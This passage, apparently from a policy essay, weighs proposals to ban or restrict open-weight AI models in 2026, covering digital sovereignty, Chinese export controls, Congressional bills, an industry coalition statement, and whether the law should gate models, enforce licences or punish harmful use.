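*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on.

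Legislators would first have to choose which models to ban. A ban on all of them would cover even small specialist models such as Tern-Vet. A ban based on training computation would be much narrower, but it could miss a small model trained for a dangerous purpose.

Lawmakers would have to decide whether to ban publishing, hosting or possessing the models. A ban on publishing new models would affect a few hundred well-known developers but not existing copies. A ban on hosting would require American sites to delete files that foreign sites could continue to offer. Only a ban on possession would cover the copy on a laptop, and enforcing it would mean searching private computers for files that look like any other data.

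A ban on open-weight releases would affect sovereignty most outside the country that imposed it. A hospital in Kenya that runs an American open-weight model can keep using it even if its relations with the supplier break down. If the United States banned such releases, the hospital would have to choose between a hosted service that a foreign company could switch off and an open-weight model from another country, probably China.

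China could also restrict its releases. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI, which worried foreign companies that rely on Chinese open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply but isn't doing so now.

### What Washington has considered

American proposals in 2026 were partly about safety and partly about competition with China. Some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation from American ones. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, one proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table".

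On 24 July, 32 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face, published a joint statement against premature restrictions on open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories accepted that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Many signatories make money from open models or from the chips and cloud services that run them, which is a reason for some caution but doesn't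 make their argument about defenders wrong.

An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. Hedlin cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that is right, restricting access to a new closed model delays the spread of its hacking abilities by about half a year, unless open-weight developers slow down too.

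Congress considered several bills:

- A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors unveiled it after a cyberattack by an OpenAI model, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
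- Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. It was advancing in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

None of them appears to have become law by early December. The government could use a power to block releases against open weights if it acted in time, but a power to shut a model down would work for hosted access and do very little about copies on private computers. If Congress also overrode state laws such as California's SB 53, it could remove existing duties to publish risk assessments before there was evidence that the federal replacement worked.

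### Should the law require gates, enforce licences or punish harm?

Requiring a gate for every open-weight model would achieve little. A click-through gate would stop few people who intend harm, and a mandatory identity check would burden millions of ordinary users while foreign sites offered the same files without one. For an exceptionally dangerous model, a gate is too weak, because one leak from a vetted group can make the weights public.

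A legislature could instead make the terms of private licences bind everyone who receives a copy. Tern's licence would then bind people who received copies without it because the nurse forgot to attach it. But companies could also impose rules on people who never agreed to them, and AIxFun's ban on disparagement would have the same force as a ban on fraud. A narrower law could require anyone who republishes a model to name its base model and keep any safety notices. Complying would take little effort, and anyone could check compliance by looking at the model's page.

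Punishing harmful uses directly is the better general approach, and Henderson and Lemley also prefer statutes to private terms for this purpose. A statute can apply to the vet, the vet's neighbour and a criminal who trained a model from scratch, and the public can debate it before it takes effect. Victims also report crimes that a developer would never notice.

However, punishment comes after the harm and depends on finding the offender. That is tolerable for many kinds of fraud, where a court can order compensation, but not for an attack that could kill thousands of people. For the few models that might make such an attack much easier, the law should put its main duties on the original developer and apply them before release, when an order to delay the release can still affect every copy.
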